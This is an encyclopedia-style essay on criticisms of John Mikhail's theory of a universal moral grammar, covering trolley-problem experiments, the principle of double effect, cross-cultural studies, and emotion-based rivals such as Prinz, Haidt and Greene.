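# Criticisms of John Mikhail's analogy between morality and language

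## Mikhail's moral grammar and the comparison with language

John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar at Georgetown University, holds that people judge acts right or wrong using an unconscious and partly innate system of rules, much as speakers judge sentences using a grammar they cannot state. He calls this system a moral grammar and its innate part, which he thinks all normal humans share, universal moral grammar. Some critics in philosophy and psychology deny that moral intuitions are the kind of evidence linguists use, or point to how much people disagree about morality. Others think that emotion explains moral judgments better than rules do, or that children could learn morality without an innate grammar.

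### Origins of the comparison

The theory is modeled on Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Chomsky asked what a person must know, mostly unconsciously, to speak a language, and he treated this knowledge as something in the individual's mind rather than a set of social conventions. The political philosopher John Rawls took up the idea in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he compared the study of our sense of justice with "the problem of describing the sense of grammaticalness" that people have for sentences of their own language. Linguists look for principles that sort sentences as a native speaker would, and these turn out to be far more elaborate than anything in a school grammar. Rawls expected that a correct account of morality would likewise need principles well beyond the norms people cite in everyday life.

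Rawls only sketched the comparison, and Mikhail set out to develop it. According to Mikhail's *Six Trolley Problem Experiments* (2011), he ran studies with Cristina Sorrentino and Elizabeth Spelke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1995 to 1999. The three presented their first findings in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (1998). Mikhail published an overview of the theory in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2007 and its fullest statement in the book *Elements of Moral Cognition* in 2011. In the book, he argues that Rawls's early work, including *A Theory of Justice*, is mainly moral psychology and only secondarily a theory of how people ought to live. The philosopher Mark Phelan suggests in a review that ethicists may find this the book's most controversial claim.

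### The argument for a moral grammar

Chomsky's argument for grammar starts from an ability that has no obvious limit. Competent speakers understand sentences that nobody has uttered before, and they can tell whether a new string of words is well formed. A finite mind cannot do this from a stored list of sentences, so it must contain some finite recipe for building and checking them. Mikhail's argument, as Phelan reconstructs it, has the same shape:

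1. A person with an adequate moral sense can judge an unlimited number of new acts permissible or impermissible.
2. That person's mind is finite, and so cannot hold a separate verdict for every act.
3. The person's mind must therefore contain a finite system of rules and concepts that yields the verdicts.

This idea predates Chomsky. Mikhail opens *The Basic Elements of Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, the chapter on section 9 in his 2011 book, with a passage from David Hume. Hume observed that our duties are nearly infinite in number, and inferred that nature cannot have given us a separate instinct for each one and that we should look for a few general principles behind them all.

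This argument alone does not show that people have something like a grammar, with several interacting rules and its own vocabulary. A single instruction to minimize deaths would also be finite and cover any number of new cases, and so would a fixed disposition to feel horror at certain kinds of act. To show that people have such a grammar, Mikhail needs a pattern of verdicts that simpler mechanisms do not reproduce. He looks for it in trolley problems, short stories in which an agent can save several people only by doing something that kills someone else.

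### Three distinctions from linguistics

Linguists separate competence, which is what a speaker tacitly knows, from performance, which is what the speaker says on some occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence and still know English. Likewise, a father may see nothing wrong with his own son's cheating but immediately recognize it as wrong in a stranger's child, so his partiality tells us little about the moral rules he tacitly knows. Rawls therefore wanted moral theory to rest on considered judgments, those made when nothing distorts people's moral capacity. Mikhail argues that judgments about trolley problems qualify. People make them quickly and without consciously applying a principle, yet hold them firmly and answer predictably.

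A second distinction separates operative principles, which produce a judgment, from expressed principles, which people cite to explain it. Every English speaker knows that "Him loves her" is wrong, but few can explain why. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) report a moral counterpart in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*. They asked people who had permitted one act in a trolley problem and forbidden another to justify the difference. Only 30% met a very lenient standard, which required them to name any factual difference between the two stories and base the judgment on it. Some of the rest wrote that it was a gut feeling, and some appealed to the greater good in one case and to the wrongness of killing in the other, without reconciling the two.

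The third distinction is between descriptive and explanatory adequacy. English speakers can say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" but cannot shorten the ending to "than Joe's". A theory that correctly states the rule (the shortened verb needs another word after it) is descriptively adequate. If it also explains how children come to follow the rule without being taught it, it is explanatorily adequate. In the moral case, a descriptively adequate theory would state the principles behind an adult's verdicts, and an explanatorily adequate one would also explain how a child acquires them. *Elements of Moral Cognition* is almost entirely about descriptive adequacy, because Mikhail thinks one must know what moral knowledge consists of before asking where it comes from. Phelan is not persuaded, since linguists could see the force of the poverty of the stimulus argument (that children hear too little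 to learn their grammar from experience alone) well before they had a good description of any grammar.

### From a story to a verdict

The theory relies heavily on two stories. In the first, a runaway train is heading for five people, and a bystander named Hank throws a switch that turns it onto a side track, where it kills one man. In the second, there is no side track. Ian is standing on a footbridge next to a large man and pushes him into the path of the train. The man's body slows the train, and the five escape.

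Readers' verdicts on such stories depend on information they aren't given, such as what Hank intends or whether the man's death is part of Ian's plan. Mikhail concludes that the reader's mind supplies the missing structure, and that a theory of moral grammar must specify how. Such a theory needs rules about what is forbidden and permitted, a vocabulary for describing acts in those rules, and a procedure for converting a story or an observed scene into that vocabulary.

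The rules include prohibitions of intentional battery and intentional homicide. Battery is a term from tort law, and in his early work Mikhail used a textbook definition of it as contact that the person touched has not permitted and that the law does not otherwise excuse. Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, came to think this definition incomplete and added that the contact must be harmful and result from a voluntary act, not an omission.

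The principle of double effect allows an otherwise forbidden act, such as battery or homicide, when four conditions are all met: the agent does not directly intend the act, the agent directly intends the good effects but not the bad ones, the good effects outweigh the bad, and the agent has no morally preferable alternative.

The conversion begins when the reader's mind puts the events in order of time and links them into causal chains. Hank throws the switch and the train turns, and then the chain divides. One branch leads to the safety of the five, and the other to the collision and the man's death. Ian's chain does not divide before the rescue. He touches the man and throws him off the bridge, which causes the train to hit him. The impact slows the train, and only then are the five safe.

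Next the mind marks effects as good or bad. In both stories the survival of the five is good and the harm to the one man is bad. The mind then assigns intentions using a presumption of innocence. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, it assumes that the agent is a person of good will who pursues good and avoids evil. It therefore takes both men to be aiming at the rescue. It also presumes that Hank does not intend the collision, because his plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. It cannot presume the same of Ian, because his plan needs the man's body in front of the train.

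The mind can then classify the events in quasi-legal terms and sort them into means, ends and side effects. Hank's act has a good end (saving the five), two neutral means (throwing the switch and turning the train) and two bad side effects (a battery and a homicide). Ian's act has the same good end, but his means are three batteries: touching the man, throwing him off the bridge and causing the train to hit him.

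The last step is to apply the rules. Hank meets every condition of double effect. He directly intends neither the battery nor the homicide, he does intend the rescue, five lives outweigh one, and his only alternative is to let the five die. His act is therefore permissible. Ian would also save five lives at the loss of one, but he fails the first condition because he commits his batteries intentionally, so the prohibition of intentional battery still applies. His act is impermissible because of the battery rather than the homicide, since the man's weight stops the train and his death plays no part in stopping it.

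Participants' answers fit both verdicts. In Mikhail's experiments, 10% thought Ian's act permissible, while a large majority thought Hank's was. Hauser and colleagues found almost the same split in a web survey of about 5,000 people, mostly from English-speaking countries, using close variants of the two stories. In that survey, 89% said a passenger may turn the trolley, and 11% said a man may push someone off a footbridge. Neither a rule to minimise deaths nor a flat ban on killing would produce this split, because each gives the same answer to both stories.

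Mikhail's analysis fits another of his stories less well. A man named Victor throws a switch that drops a large man from a footbridge into the path of the train. Victor uses the man exactly as Ian does, yet 37% of participants judged his act permissible. On Mikhail's analysis, Victor commits two batteries to Ian's three, because he never touches the man himself. Phelan doubts that this explains the gap. The touch counts as an intentional battery only if participants suppose that Ian knows he is bringing about a battery by touching the man, and Phelan finds it implausible that they suppose this. Mikhail stipulates that the agents in his stories know the effects of what they do. The prohibition as he states it also has no degrees. One intentional battery is enough to break it, so the number of batteries should not matter unless the theory adds an account of how additional batteries make a wrong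 worse or a verdict less certain.

### Three claims in one theory

In slides for a 2017 lecture, Mikhail described moral judgment as computational, unconscious, innate and a property of the species. He also attributed it to domain-specific algorithms, which handle only one subject matter. These claims are separable, and critics rarely attack all of them at once.

One claim is that people reach moral verdicts through unconscious, rule-based computations over causes, intentions and effects. Someone could accept this and still deny that these computations are specific to morality. People order events, trace causes and guess at intentions whenever they follow a story, even one with no moral content, so the early steps in Mikhail's account may well draw on general abilities. Classifying acts as batteries and applying the rules of permission are more plausibly specific to morality. Hauser and colleagues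 make a similar point about memory, which moral judgment requires but which people also use to play tennis and find their way home.

The remaining claim is innateness, and it does not follow from the other two. Children might build rules specific to morality from what adults tell them and how adults react. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, grants that people everywhere have moral rules but denies that anyone has yet shown morality to be innate. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, take an intermediate position. They find little evidence that moral judgments follow the model of principles and parameters, on which innate principles are fixed and experience selects among a limited number of options. But they think the ease with which people learn morality suggests that the brain is somehow prepared for it.

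### Mikhail's version and Hauser's

Some of the best-known objections target Marc Hauser's version of the theory rather than Mikhail's. Hauser, a psychologist, developed it in his book *Moral Minds* (2006) and with Liane Young and Fiery Cushman. The two versions have much in common. Mikhail co-authored the web survey, and Hauser and colleagues refer readers to Mikhail's work for a detailed account of how the mind represents acts.

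Hauser and Mikhail differ most over culture. Hauser and his co-authors suppose that each culture sets parameters in a universal moral grammar, such as those that determine when killing is permissible and who may kill to restore a family's honour. Mikhail emphasises what people share, and thinks that moral systems agree more than languages do. Evidence against moral parameters therefore weakens Hauser's version more than Mikhail's, though even Hauser and his co-authors say that the comparison with language could survive without them. Hauser and his co-authors also offer two accounts of the role of emotion. In the strong version, unconscious analysis of an act produces the verdict, and any emotion comes afterwards. In the weak version, the analysis still comes first but may lead to a judgment through emotion or reasoning. Mikhail is closer to the strong version, since he takes emotions to be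 responses to an earlier mental appraisal.

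## Whether moral intuitions are evidence as intuitions about grammar are

A linguist who wants to know whether a string of words is an English sentence can ask English speakers, and one is often enough. Critics of Mikhail doubt that moral intuitions can serve as evidence in the same way. Some object that moral opinions, unlike a speaker's sense of grammar, do not determine what is correct. Others object that people agree about grammar far more than about morality.

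### Authority

R. M. Hare (1973), in *Rawls' Theory of Justice*, raised the objection about authority against Rawls decades before Mikhail's book. Competent speakers cannot all be wrong about their own language. If English speakers generally accept a sentence, it is correct English, because their acceptance is what makes it correct. But a society's shared moral opinions can be wrong, as they would be if nearly everyone thought slavery permissible. Hare concluded that a theorist who tests moral principles against shared judgments is a kind of subjectivist, because the theorist substitutes agreement for truth.

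Peter Singer made a related criticism in *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974) and returned to it in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). Singer, who traces many moral judgments to upbringing, thinks a moral theory should tell people what to do. A theory built to fit our ordinary moral judgments rules out the possibility that we should ignore them and do whatever has the best consequences. Ian, on the footbridge, could learn that nine people in ten have an unconscious rule against pushing the man and still have to decide whether to push him.

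In the third part of *Elements of Moral Cognition*, Mikhail replies that these critics misunderstand the purpose of the analogy, which is to help describe people's moral sense and how they acquire it. Whether the principles of that moral sense are justified is, for him, a further question. He holds that the "descriptive takes precedence over the normative" (quoted in Florian Demont's *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, 2013). This is a good answer as psychology, since an account of why people once approved of slavery can be true even though slavery was wrong. Miklós Kürthy's *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty* (2019), which defends the linguistic analogy, keeps strictly to this position and argues that one can study moral cognition without taking sides in ethics, a claim Hare could accept.

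Moral and grammatical intuitions still differ, even for a psychologist. Phelan notes Mikhail's own observation that people often experience their trolley verdicts as objective and not as matters of taste. Someone who learns that another society approves of slavery usually concludes that it is making a mistake, whereas an English speaker who learns that Japanese puts the verb last does not conclude this about the Japanese. A theory of moral judgment has to describe people's belief that they are right about what others may do, and grammar offers no model for that belief.

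Mikhail also wants more than the narrow claim. Demont quotes the book's reading of Rawls, on which a principle can gain justification in stages. It gains some by fitting people's considered judgments, more by helping to explain how they acquire their moral sense, and still more if one can prove that rational choosers would adopt it. Hare's objection applies to the early stages. Suppose children are born ready to favor their own group, and this explains many adult verdicts. A rule of group loyalty would then describe those verdicts correctly, but that would give nobody a reason to obey it. Mikhail could say that favoritism distorts moral judgment and so lies outside moral competence. But without psychological evidence that it comes from some other part of the mind, he can call it a distortion only because he already thinks it wrong.

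This matters because supporters of the theory hope to draw moral conclusions from it. In 2013 the *Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies* held a symposium on the book, with commentaries by Aaron Zimmerman, David Enoch, and, jointly, Emmanuel Chemla, Paul Egré and Philippe Schlenker. In *Symposium on "Elements of Moral Cognition" in Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies*, Mikhail announced his reply and listed among its topics the relations between descriptive and normative ethics and "the naturalistic foundation of human rights".

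In *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, Matthias Mahlmann (2023), a legal theorist who shares Mikhail's approach, shows how such an argument might go. He argues that people's judgments about justice follow principles of equal treatment, and that only equal rights for all humans satisfy those principles. He also points out that the great political struggles were mostly about what makes people equals. A defender of aristocratic privilege could agree that equals deserve equal treatment but insist that equality depends on noble birth. Evidence that everybody shares the principle will not settle that dispute. Mahlmann settles it with a moral argument, that humanity is the only reasonable basis for assigning rights. So Mikhail's reply defends his psychology against Hare, but it contains no argument from psychology to rights.

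### Where the "ought" comes from

Demont grants Mikhail the Chomskyan framework but asks whether the model explains even the thought that someone *ought* not to do something. He argues that labeling the harm to Ian's victim as bad does not yet give the mind a prohibition, since the badness of an effect may be just another fact about the situation. He also thinks the next step, the presumption of innocence, makes wrongdoers look like people with defective instincts who need treatment, not punishment. This objection is weaker, because evidence of bad intent overrides the presumption.

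The prohibition finally appears when the mind classifies what Ian does as battery. Demont asks how a theory that explains moral judgment entirely by people's internal states can use a definition that lawyers wrote. If the concept is innate, he finds it hard to imagine what would show that a child tacitly grasps it. If people instead pick up the concept from those around them, then society supplies the prohibition and the moral grammar only applies it.

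Mikhail can answer the worry about legal definitions by treating the definition of battery as a theorist's description, and he has revised it. Linguists likewise use the term "noun phrase" to describe what a four-year-old knows, though no four-year-old understands the term. A psychologist also doesn't need to derive a real obligation from facts, only to explain why people believe there is one. But Demont is right that Mikhail's model assumes the prohibition of battery. The model explains why pushing the man counts as a battery and why Hank's battery is excusable, but not why people consider battery forbidden in the first place. To explain that, Mikhail needs a theory of how people acquire their moral rules.

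### Agreement within a population

Linguists often use their own intuitions as data, and Phelan thinks this is reasonable because speakers overwhelmingly agree with one another and with the linguists. People agree less about trolley problems. Participants agree about Ian's case, but in many of Mikhail's other cases only a narrow majority favors one answer. Mikhail deals with this by treating the most common answer to each story as the considered judgment.

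Phelan's main example is a pair of stories about a runaway train. In the first, Ned can throw a switch to send the train onto a side track that later rejoins the main one. A heavy man is stuck on the side track, and hitting him will slow the train enough for the five workers ahead to escape. Oscar has the same choice, except that the man on his side track is standing in front of a heavy object, which will slow the train instead. So only Ned needs the man's body to save the five. In Mikhail's data, 52% said that Ned may not throw the switch, and 62% said that Oscar may.

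If the most common answer counts as the considered judgment, Ned's act is impermissible and Oscar's is permissible, as the principle of double effect requires. But about 48% of participants presumably permitted Ned's act, which is closer to the 62% who permitted Oscar's than to the 10% who permitted Ian's, and Mikhail still puts Ned in the same class as Ian. If another three participants in a hundred had permitted Ned's act, the considered judgment would have been that it was permissible, and the theory would have had a counterexample.

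Mikhail calls his procedure a simplifying assumption. He argues in the book that anyone who studies a mental system must find reasonable ways to reduce its complexity and identify its basic properties. In his reply to the symposium, he again discussed idealization and the use of statistical data, along with whether other researchers can replicate his trolley results.

Linguists do idealize, but they set aside the majority's judgment of a sentence only when they can explain the error. Most people reject "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" when they first hear it. Linguists usually classify it as grammatical because it follows the same rule as "The mouse the cat bit died", and because there is independent evidence that listeners run out of memory when clauses nest this deeply. Mikhail would need a similar explanation for the 48% who disagree with his classification of Ned. Perhaps these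 participants misread the story, have a slightly different moral grammar, or have the same grammar but find the case borderline. These explanations can be tested, since misreadings should become rarer if the experimenter explains the story again, people with different grammars should give the same answers a month later, and people who find the case borderline should report that they are unsure.

Demont has a different worry about considered judgments, which Mikhail describes as the judgments that the theorist believes are truly evidence of an underlying competence. The theorist who selects the data also builds the theory, and may come to count as evidence only what the theory predicts, which would make the predictions trivially true. Mikhail's rule of using the most common answer gives some protection against this, because anyone can apply it without knowing the theory. But as Phelan points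 out, there is no particular reason to think that 52% of participants are displaying their competence and 48% are not.

Mahlmann offers other criteria. He takes considered judgments to be reflective, dispassionate, and free from self-interest and factual error. He recommends artificial cases with little political or cultural content, and rejects opinions about abortion as useless for studying the moral faculty. These criteria are mostly independent of any particular moral grammar, which helps with Demont's problem, but they raise two difficulties. First, Mahlmann asks for reflective judgments, while Mikhail values trolley judgments partly because they are immediate and spontaneous, and people may not give the same answer about Ned before and after thinking it over. Second, a researcher who leaves out the subjects people disagree about most will find a good deal of agreement, which is a serious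 bias if the aim is to show that people's moralities are alike, though harmless if the aim is to discover how people process trolley cases.

Mikhail could predict more modestly, about Ned and Oscar, only that people will approve less of an act when it uses someone's body as a means, whatever the majority thinks of either act. His data on the two cases would support this. But his theory would then need degrees of acceptability, which it also lacks in Victor's case.

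### Agreement between cultures

Mikhail expects cultures to agree about morality. The largest test of this so far with trolley problems is *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues. The participants were visitors to a website, so they were not a representative sample of humanity. They judged a switch case like Hank's, a footbridge case like Ian's, and a loop case in which the trolley turns onto a side track and the man's body stops it, as in Ned's.

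In every country, participants approved most of the switch, less of the loop and least of the footbridge. That order is unlikely to have arisen separately in 42 countries, and Awad and colleagues attribute it to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. The levels of approval are harder for Mikhail to explain. The average across countries was 81% for the switch, 72% for the loop and 51% for the footbridge. If the most common answer is the considered judgment, then the loop is clearly permissible and pushing the man is narrowly permissible, yet Mikhail's participants narrowly rejected an act similar to the loop in Ned's story. The levels also varied considerably between countries. Approval tended to be lower where people find it hard to leave old relationships and form new ones, perhaps because refusing to sacrifice someone reassures partners they can't easily replace.

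In *Situational Factors Shape Moral Judgements in the Trolley Dilemma*, Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) tested whether about 27,500 people in 45 countries object more to a sacrifice when the agent uses personal force, such as the strength of his own arms, and whether this matters more when he intends the harm. People in every group of countries objected more to personal force. The evidence that intention strengthens the effect was clear in Western countries and inconclusive in Eastern and Southern ones. Mikhail's rules contain no term for personal force, so his grammar does not predict this cross-cultural regularity. Agreement across countries is therefore evidence that people share some moral psychology, but further evidence is needed to show that it is the one Mikhail describes.

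Both studies relied on people who could take part in an online survey. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment*, interviewed 322 people in eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners, and in two Western communities, one urban and one rural. Participants heard stories about theft, poisoning, injury or breaking a food taboo, sometimes done on purpose and sometimes not. They said how bad the act was and whether the person deserved punishment. The weight they gave to intention differed greatly between societies, and in some cases they gave it none. On Yasawa, in Fiji, people judged deliberate and accidental acts about equally.

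If this result is sound, it threatens Mikhail's analogy more than any disagreement about trolleys does, because most of his analysis depends on what agents intend. The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks it shows very little. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, on the Cognition and Culture website, he points out that the Yasawans gave nearly the same mild rating to every act, from theft to poisoning. He suspects they thought it polite or proper to point to the middle of the five-point scale. He also doubts that words like "bad person" and "on purpose" mean the same in all ten societies. The theft story was also about strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another and tolerate stealing from tourist resorts more than stealing from fellow villagers.

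Barrett replied on the same page that some, much or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories. He and his co-authors had deliberately avoided inventing an explanation for each society, and he regards the data as valuable without one. That is a reasonable defense of publishing the data, but Barrett concedes most of what Mikhail needs. Another commentator, Thom Scott-Phillips, objected that the paper's headline describes variation in moral judgments, when the study establishes only that answers vary.

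The paper also mentions that Yasawa belongs to a region where norms discourage people from speculating aloud about what others are thinking. Such a norm could affect what Yasawans say without changing their private judgments, in which case the result concerns performance and not competence. But it could equally have taught them to judge without considering intentions. Barrett and colleagues concluded only that people everywhere can reason about intentions, and that they may not always use this ability in the same way, or at all, when they judge. Sperber finds this close to common sense, since a universal factor can still appear in different ways in different places. Mikhail makes the stronger claim that people everywhere have a rule against intentional battery, and a universal ability to notice intentions is not enough to support it.

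### Moral parameters and possible refutations

A defender of the analogy can reply that languages differ too, and that Chomsky never took this as evidence against universal grammar. In the principles and parameters model, such differences come from a few innate options. For example, English puts verbs before their objects and uses prepositions, while Japanese puts verbs after their objects and uses postpositions. Linguists have proposed that a single choice accounts for both differences. If so, a child who worked out that choice from a few simple sentences would learn much more about the language than those sentences contain.

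Rex and Abrantes find little evidence for moral parameters like those that Hauser and colleagues propose. To show that a moral difference between two societies reflects a parameter, a researcher would have to identify, as with verbs, a small set of options that children have from the start, and preferably other moral differences that follow from the choice. Nobody has done this for killing in defense of family honor, for example. Awad and colleagues found that approval varies by degrees between countries, which suggests that no parameter is involved. This is weak evidence, though, because a national average could vary by degrees even if each person had one of only two settings.

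Because Mikhail relies less on parameters than Hauser does, he is less able to explain moral differences between cultures. Kürthy avoids this problem by defending the analogy as a research program that does not require morality to have a universal innate basis like the one language is supposed to have. This makes the analogy easier to defend, but it also means that no discovery about cultural variation could count against it.

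Evidence could count against Mikhail's own theory. The theory can accommodate societies that disagree about facts or about who deserves protection, or that differ in how readily they approve of sacrificing one person to save others. But it would be very hard to reconcile with a society whose members understood the scenarios and still thought it better to push a man off a footbridge than to turn a train toward him. It would also be very hard to reconcile with a society where people gave no weight to whether an injury was deliberate, even in their private judgments.

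In *Mayan Morality* (2010), Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser describe a milder case. Rural Mayans who spoke Tseltal judged harm worse as a means than as a side effect, as people elsewhere do, but they did not make the usual distinction between causing harm by acting and the less serious wrong of causing it by failing to act. Follow-up questions suggested that they had understood the stories. Mikhail's revised prohibition of battery covers acts and not omissions. His grammar also includes a rescue principle, so he could answer that these villagers have an unusually strong duty to rescue. But he could explain almost any difference this way after it was found, so he would need to say beforehand how far the rescue principle may vary.

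Sperber has suggested a better way to look for the more serious counterexamples. Anthropologists who know a society well would first find out whether its members ever judge accidental and deliberate harms alike, and whether they condemn intentions that nobody acts on. They would then design experiments suited to that society to detect intuitions that people's official beliefs might hide. This would make it more difficult to compare societies numerically, but a finding that intention played no role would be much harder to explain away than the answers from Yasawa.

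## Whether emotions or rules produce moral judgments

Most people who read that Ian pushed a man off a footbridge feel some horror and judge that he acted wrongly. The horror may come first and help produce the judgment. It may be the judgment itself, if thinking an act wrong is just a way of feeling about it. Or it may be a reaction to a judgment the mind has already made. Mikhail thinks emotions are mostly reactions to moral judgments, so he expects people's judgments to follow the rules of moral grammar even when they feel little. Sentimentalists think moral judgments consist in emotions or depend on them, so they expect judgments to change when feelings do.

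### Prinz's sentiments and the moral organ

Prinz's *Resisting the Linguistic Analogy* (2008) is a commentary on Hauser, Young and Cushman, so it criticizes their version of the theory. Prinz proposed that emotions constitute moral judgments, though not every flash of irritation is one. As he had explained a year earlier, to have a moral attitude toward stealing, a person must be disposed to feel an emotion of blame toward herself if she steals (such as guilt) and toward other people if they do (such as anger). He calls this lasting disposition a sentiment. It has to cover thefts that do not affect her, and if she is morally mature, she will probably also be angry at a thief who feels no guilt.

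Prinz thinks guilt and anger could do all this, so he sees no need for a dedicated moral organ. He also appeals to evidence from psychopaths and people with brain damage, as does the philosopher Ron Mallon in his commentary *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*. If the brain had a moral organ, some injury or disorder should impair only moral judgment, but in the known cases the person has other problems as well.

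Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, sets out the argument behind Prinz's view, which is that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment and therefore constitute it. The last step is doubtful. If every moral judgment caused a particular kind of anger, and nothing else caused it, the anger would be present exactly when the judgment was, but it would still be an effect of the judgment, as Mikhail thinks.

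The evidence that emotion is sufficient for moral judgment also has problems. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, and some of them condemned a blameless character when the word appeared in his story. Jones (2006), in *Metaethics and emotions research*, objects that these people count as understanding moral concepts only if they would take back their verdict on learning that hypnosis fully explained it. A person might well take back the verdict and still feel disgusted. A moment of induced disgust also doesn't qualify as a sentiment by Prinz's own standard.

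Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, replied that Prinz had left out the most important step, which comes before the emotion. People get angry when they stub a toe, without thinking that anyone has done wrong. Someone who blames Ian but not Hank must already have detected a difference between their acts when the emotion begins. So Prinz needs a mechanism that applies principles to descriptions of acts and then triggers blame. They concluded that his sentiment is "apparently identical to what we call the moral faculty."

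Some analysis comes before the emotion, but this does not show that the analysis is specifically moral. Someone who is afraid of dogs has to recognize a dog before feeling fear, but that is no reason to infer that the brain has a faculty for dogs. Hauser and colleagues accept part of this point, and claim that only the principles that turn representations of actions, causes and intentions into a verdict are specifically moral.

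Hauser and his co-authors had evidence for three such principles from about 300 participants, who judged harm to be worse when someone causes it by acting rather than by failing to act, when it is a means rather than a side effect, and when it involves physical contact. The judgments fitted the principles in 17 of 18 pairs of stories. But they admitted that they could not yet say whether the principles belong to a moral faculty or to the general systems that supply it with information. Cushman and Young later argued in a 2011 paper that such patterns come from nonmoral representations. If so, even the distinction between means and side effects may come from outside moral judgment.

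### Patients with little emotion

On brain damage, Hauser and colleagues answered that earlier researchers had used the wrong tests. Some had scored how well patients justified their opinions, and others had asked psychopaths only to tell moral offenses from breaches of convention. Neither test measures how a person judges a hard case. With Michael Koenigs, Antonio Damasio and others, they gave moral dilemmas to six people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex had been damaged on both sides in adulthood. This region, low in the front of the brain, helps to connect emotion with decisions. People with this damage react weakly to upsetting pictures and to thoughts of what might have been.

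The six patients were more likely than healthy people or people with other brain damage to approve of emotionally charged harms that served the greater good, such as throwing a man off a bridge to save five people. They gave normal answers to nonmoral dilemmas, moral dilemmas with less direct harm, and emotional dilemmas on which the comparison groups agreed. They differed only on emotional dilemmas where members of those groups disagreed with one another.

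Six patients is a small sample, but Mario Mendez and colleagues found something similar in people with frontotemporal dementia, which blunts emotion and empathy. Of these patients, 57% said they would push the man off the footbridge, compared with 23% of Alzheimer's patients and 19% of healthy participants. Most people in all three groups said they would throw the switch.

These results are hard for Mikhail to explain. If emotion only follows the verdict, losing emotion should not change the verdict. If emotion mostly distorts moral judgment, patients with less of it should show their moral competence more clearly than other people do, yet they are more likely to permit what his grammar forbids. He could reply that the damage also affects the moral grammar, since these brain regions do more than produce emotion. To test this, researchers could ask the patients whether the man's fall was part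 of the plan to save the five. If they understand that it was, they still analyze the act correctly but no longer treat the prohibition as binding.

The patients give Prinz little support either, because they still condemn many acts. He can say that they have enough emotion left for the easy cases, but then the data are consistent with both his view and the view that emotion only contributes to some judgments. Hauser and colleagues concluded only that emotion may help shape the information that the moral faculty uses.

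### Haidt's social intuitionism

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, agrees with Mikhail that people reach most moral verdicts quickly and often cannot say why. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he argued that emotionally driven intuitions produce these verdicts, and that people reason afterwards to defend them. He allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a moral conclusion, but thought this unusual.

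Mikhail complains that Haidt says almost nothing about how a situation produces one intuition and not another. The stories about Hank and Ian are nearly the same length and have the same number of deaths, so a theory has to explain which features of them the mind detects. The criticism is fair, but it leaves open whether the mechanism that detects those features is emotional.

People can also explain some of their moral judgments better than others. When Hauser and colleagues asked participants to justify their judgments, 80% could identify the difference between action and omission and 60% the difference that physical contact made, but only 30% could identify the difference between a means and a side effect. So the intuitions people can't explain, which interest both Haidt and Mikhail, are most common for the distinction between means and side effects, the principle Mikhail relies on most.

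Haidt's work suggests another objection, that trolley problems concern only harm. In interviews in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. Many participants condemned these acts, and rules against battery and homicide cannot explain why. Haidt and his collaborators later proposed several innate foundations of morality, including loyalty, authority and purity as well as care and fairness.

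Mikhail could add other prohibitions to his grammar, and he can reasonably begin with a small part of morality, as linguists begin with a few constructions. Hauser and colleagues mention a possible bias against sex with close relatives, which may have evolved and which culture can partly modify. They leave open whether it belongs to moral competence. But the more of these separate aversions a theory includes, the less it explains by analyzing causes and intentions, and the more it resembles Haidt's.

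### Greene's two processes and Mikhail's reply

The psychologist Joshua Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, argues for what he calls a dual-process theory, in which fast emotional responses tend to produce judgments that an act is wrong whatever good it does, while slower, controlled reasoning tends to produce judgments that weigh costs and benefits. The thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a strong emotional response, perhaps because our ancestors lived with hand-to-hand violence long before switches existed. The thought of throwing a switch provokes little or no such response, so people compare the number of lives saved and lost.

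Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered "personal" dilemmas like Ian's and "impersonal" ones like Hank's. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that researchers associate with emotion, including the amygdala, and impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with reasoning and control. Participants who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer than those who condemned it, as we would expect if they first had to overcome an emotional reaction. Response times for impersonal dilemmas didn't differ in this way.

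To sort the dilemmas, the team called a harm personal if one could reasonably expect it to cause serious bodily injury to a particular person or members of a particular group, and if it did not result from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else.

Mikhail's comment on Greene, *Moral Cognition and Computational Theory*, begins with the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The top level is what the system computes and why, and the lower two are the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry it out. A calculator and an abacus both add, but by different procedures and with different parts, and nobody could understand either without knowing what addition is. Mikhail thinks that Greene studied the brain before working out what it computes when a person judges an act. Greene's definition assumes that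 people have already decided who is likely to be hurt and whether a threat existed beforehand, but he does not explain how they decide.

Mikhail also offers two counterexamples. In the first, Luke throws a frail man out of the path of a train, injuring him but saving his life. This harm is personal by Greene's definition, yet 93% of participants permitted it. In the second, Steve turns a train away from one man and toward five. This harm is impersonal, yet 85% forbade it. Mikhail's grammar accounts for both judgments, because participants assume that the frail man would consent to being thrown, and because the deaths Steve causes outweigh the life he saves.

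Greene answered that he never claimed that people condemn every personal harm or permit every impersonal one. In his view, a personal harm produces an emotional response, but reasoning can override it, and does so easily when the victim benefits. People judge an impersonal harm by weighing its costs and benefits, and the costs of Steve's act outweigh its benefits. This answers the counterexamples, but it also means that knowing whether a harm is personal is not enough to predict the verdict.

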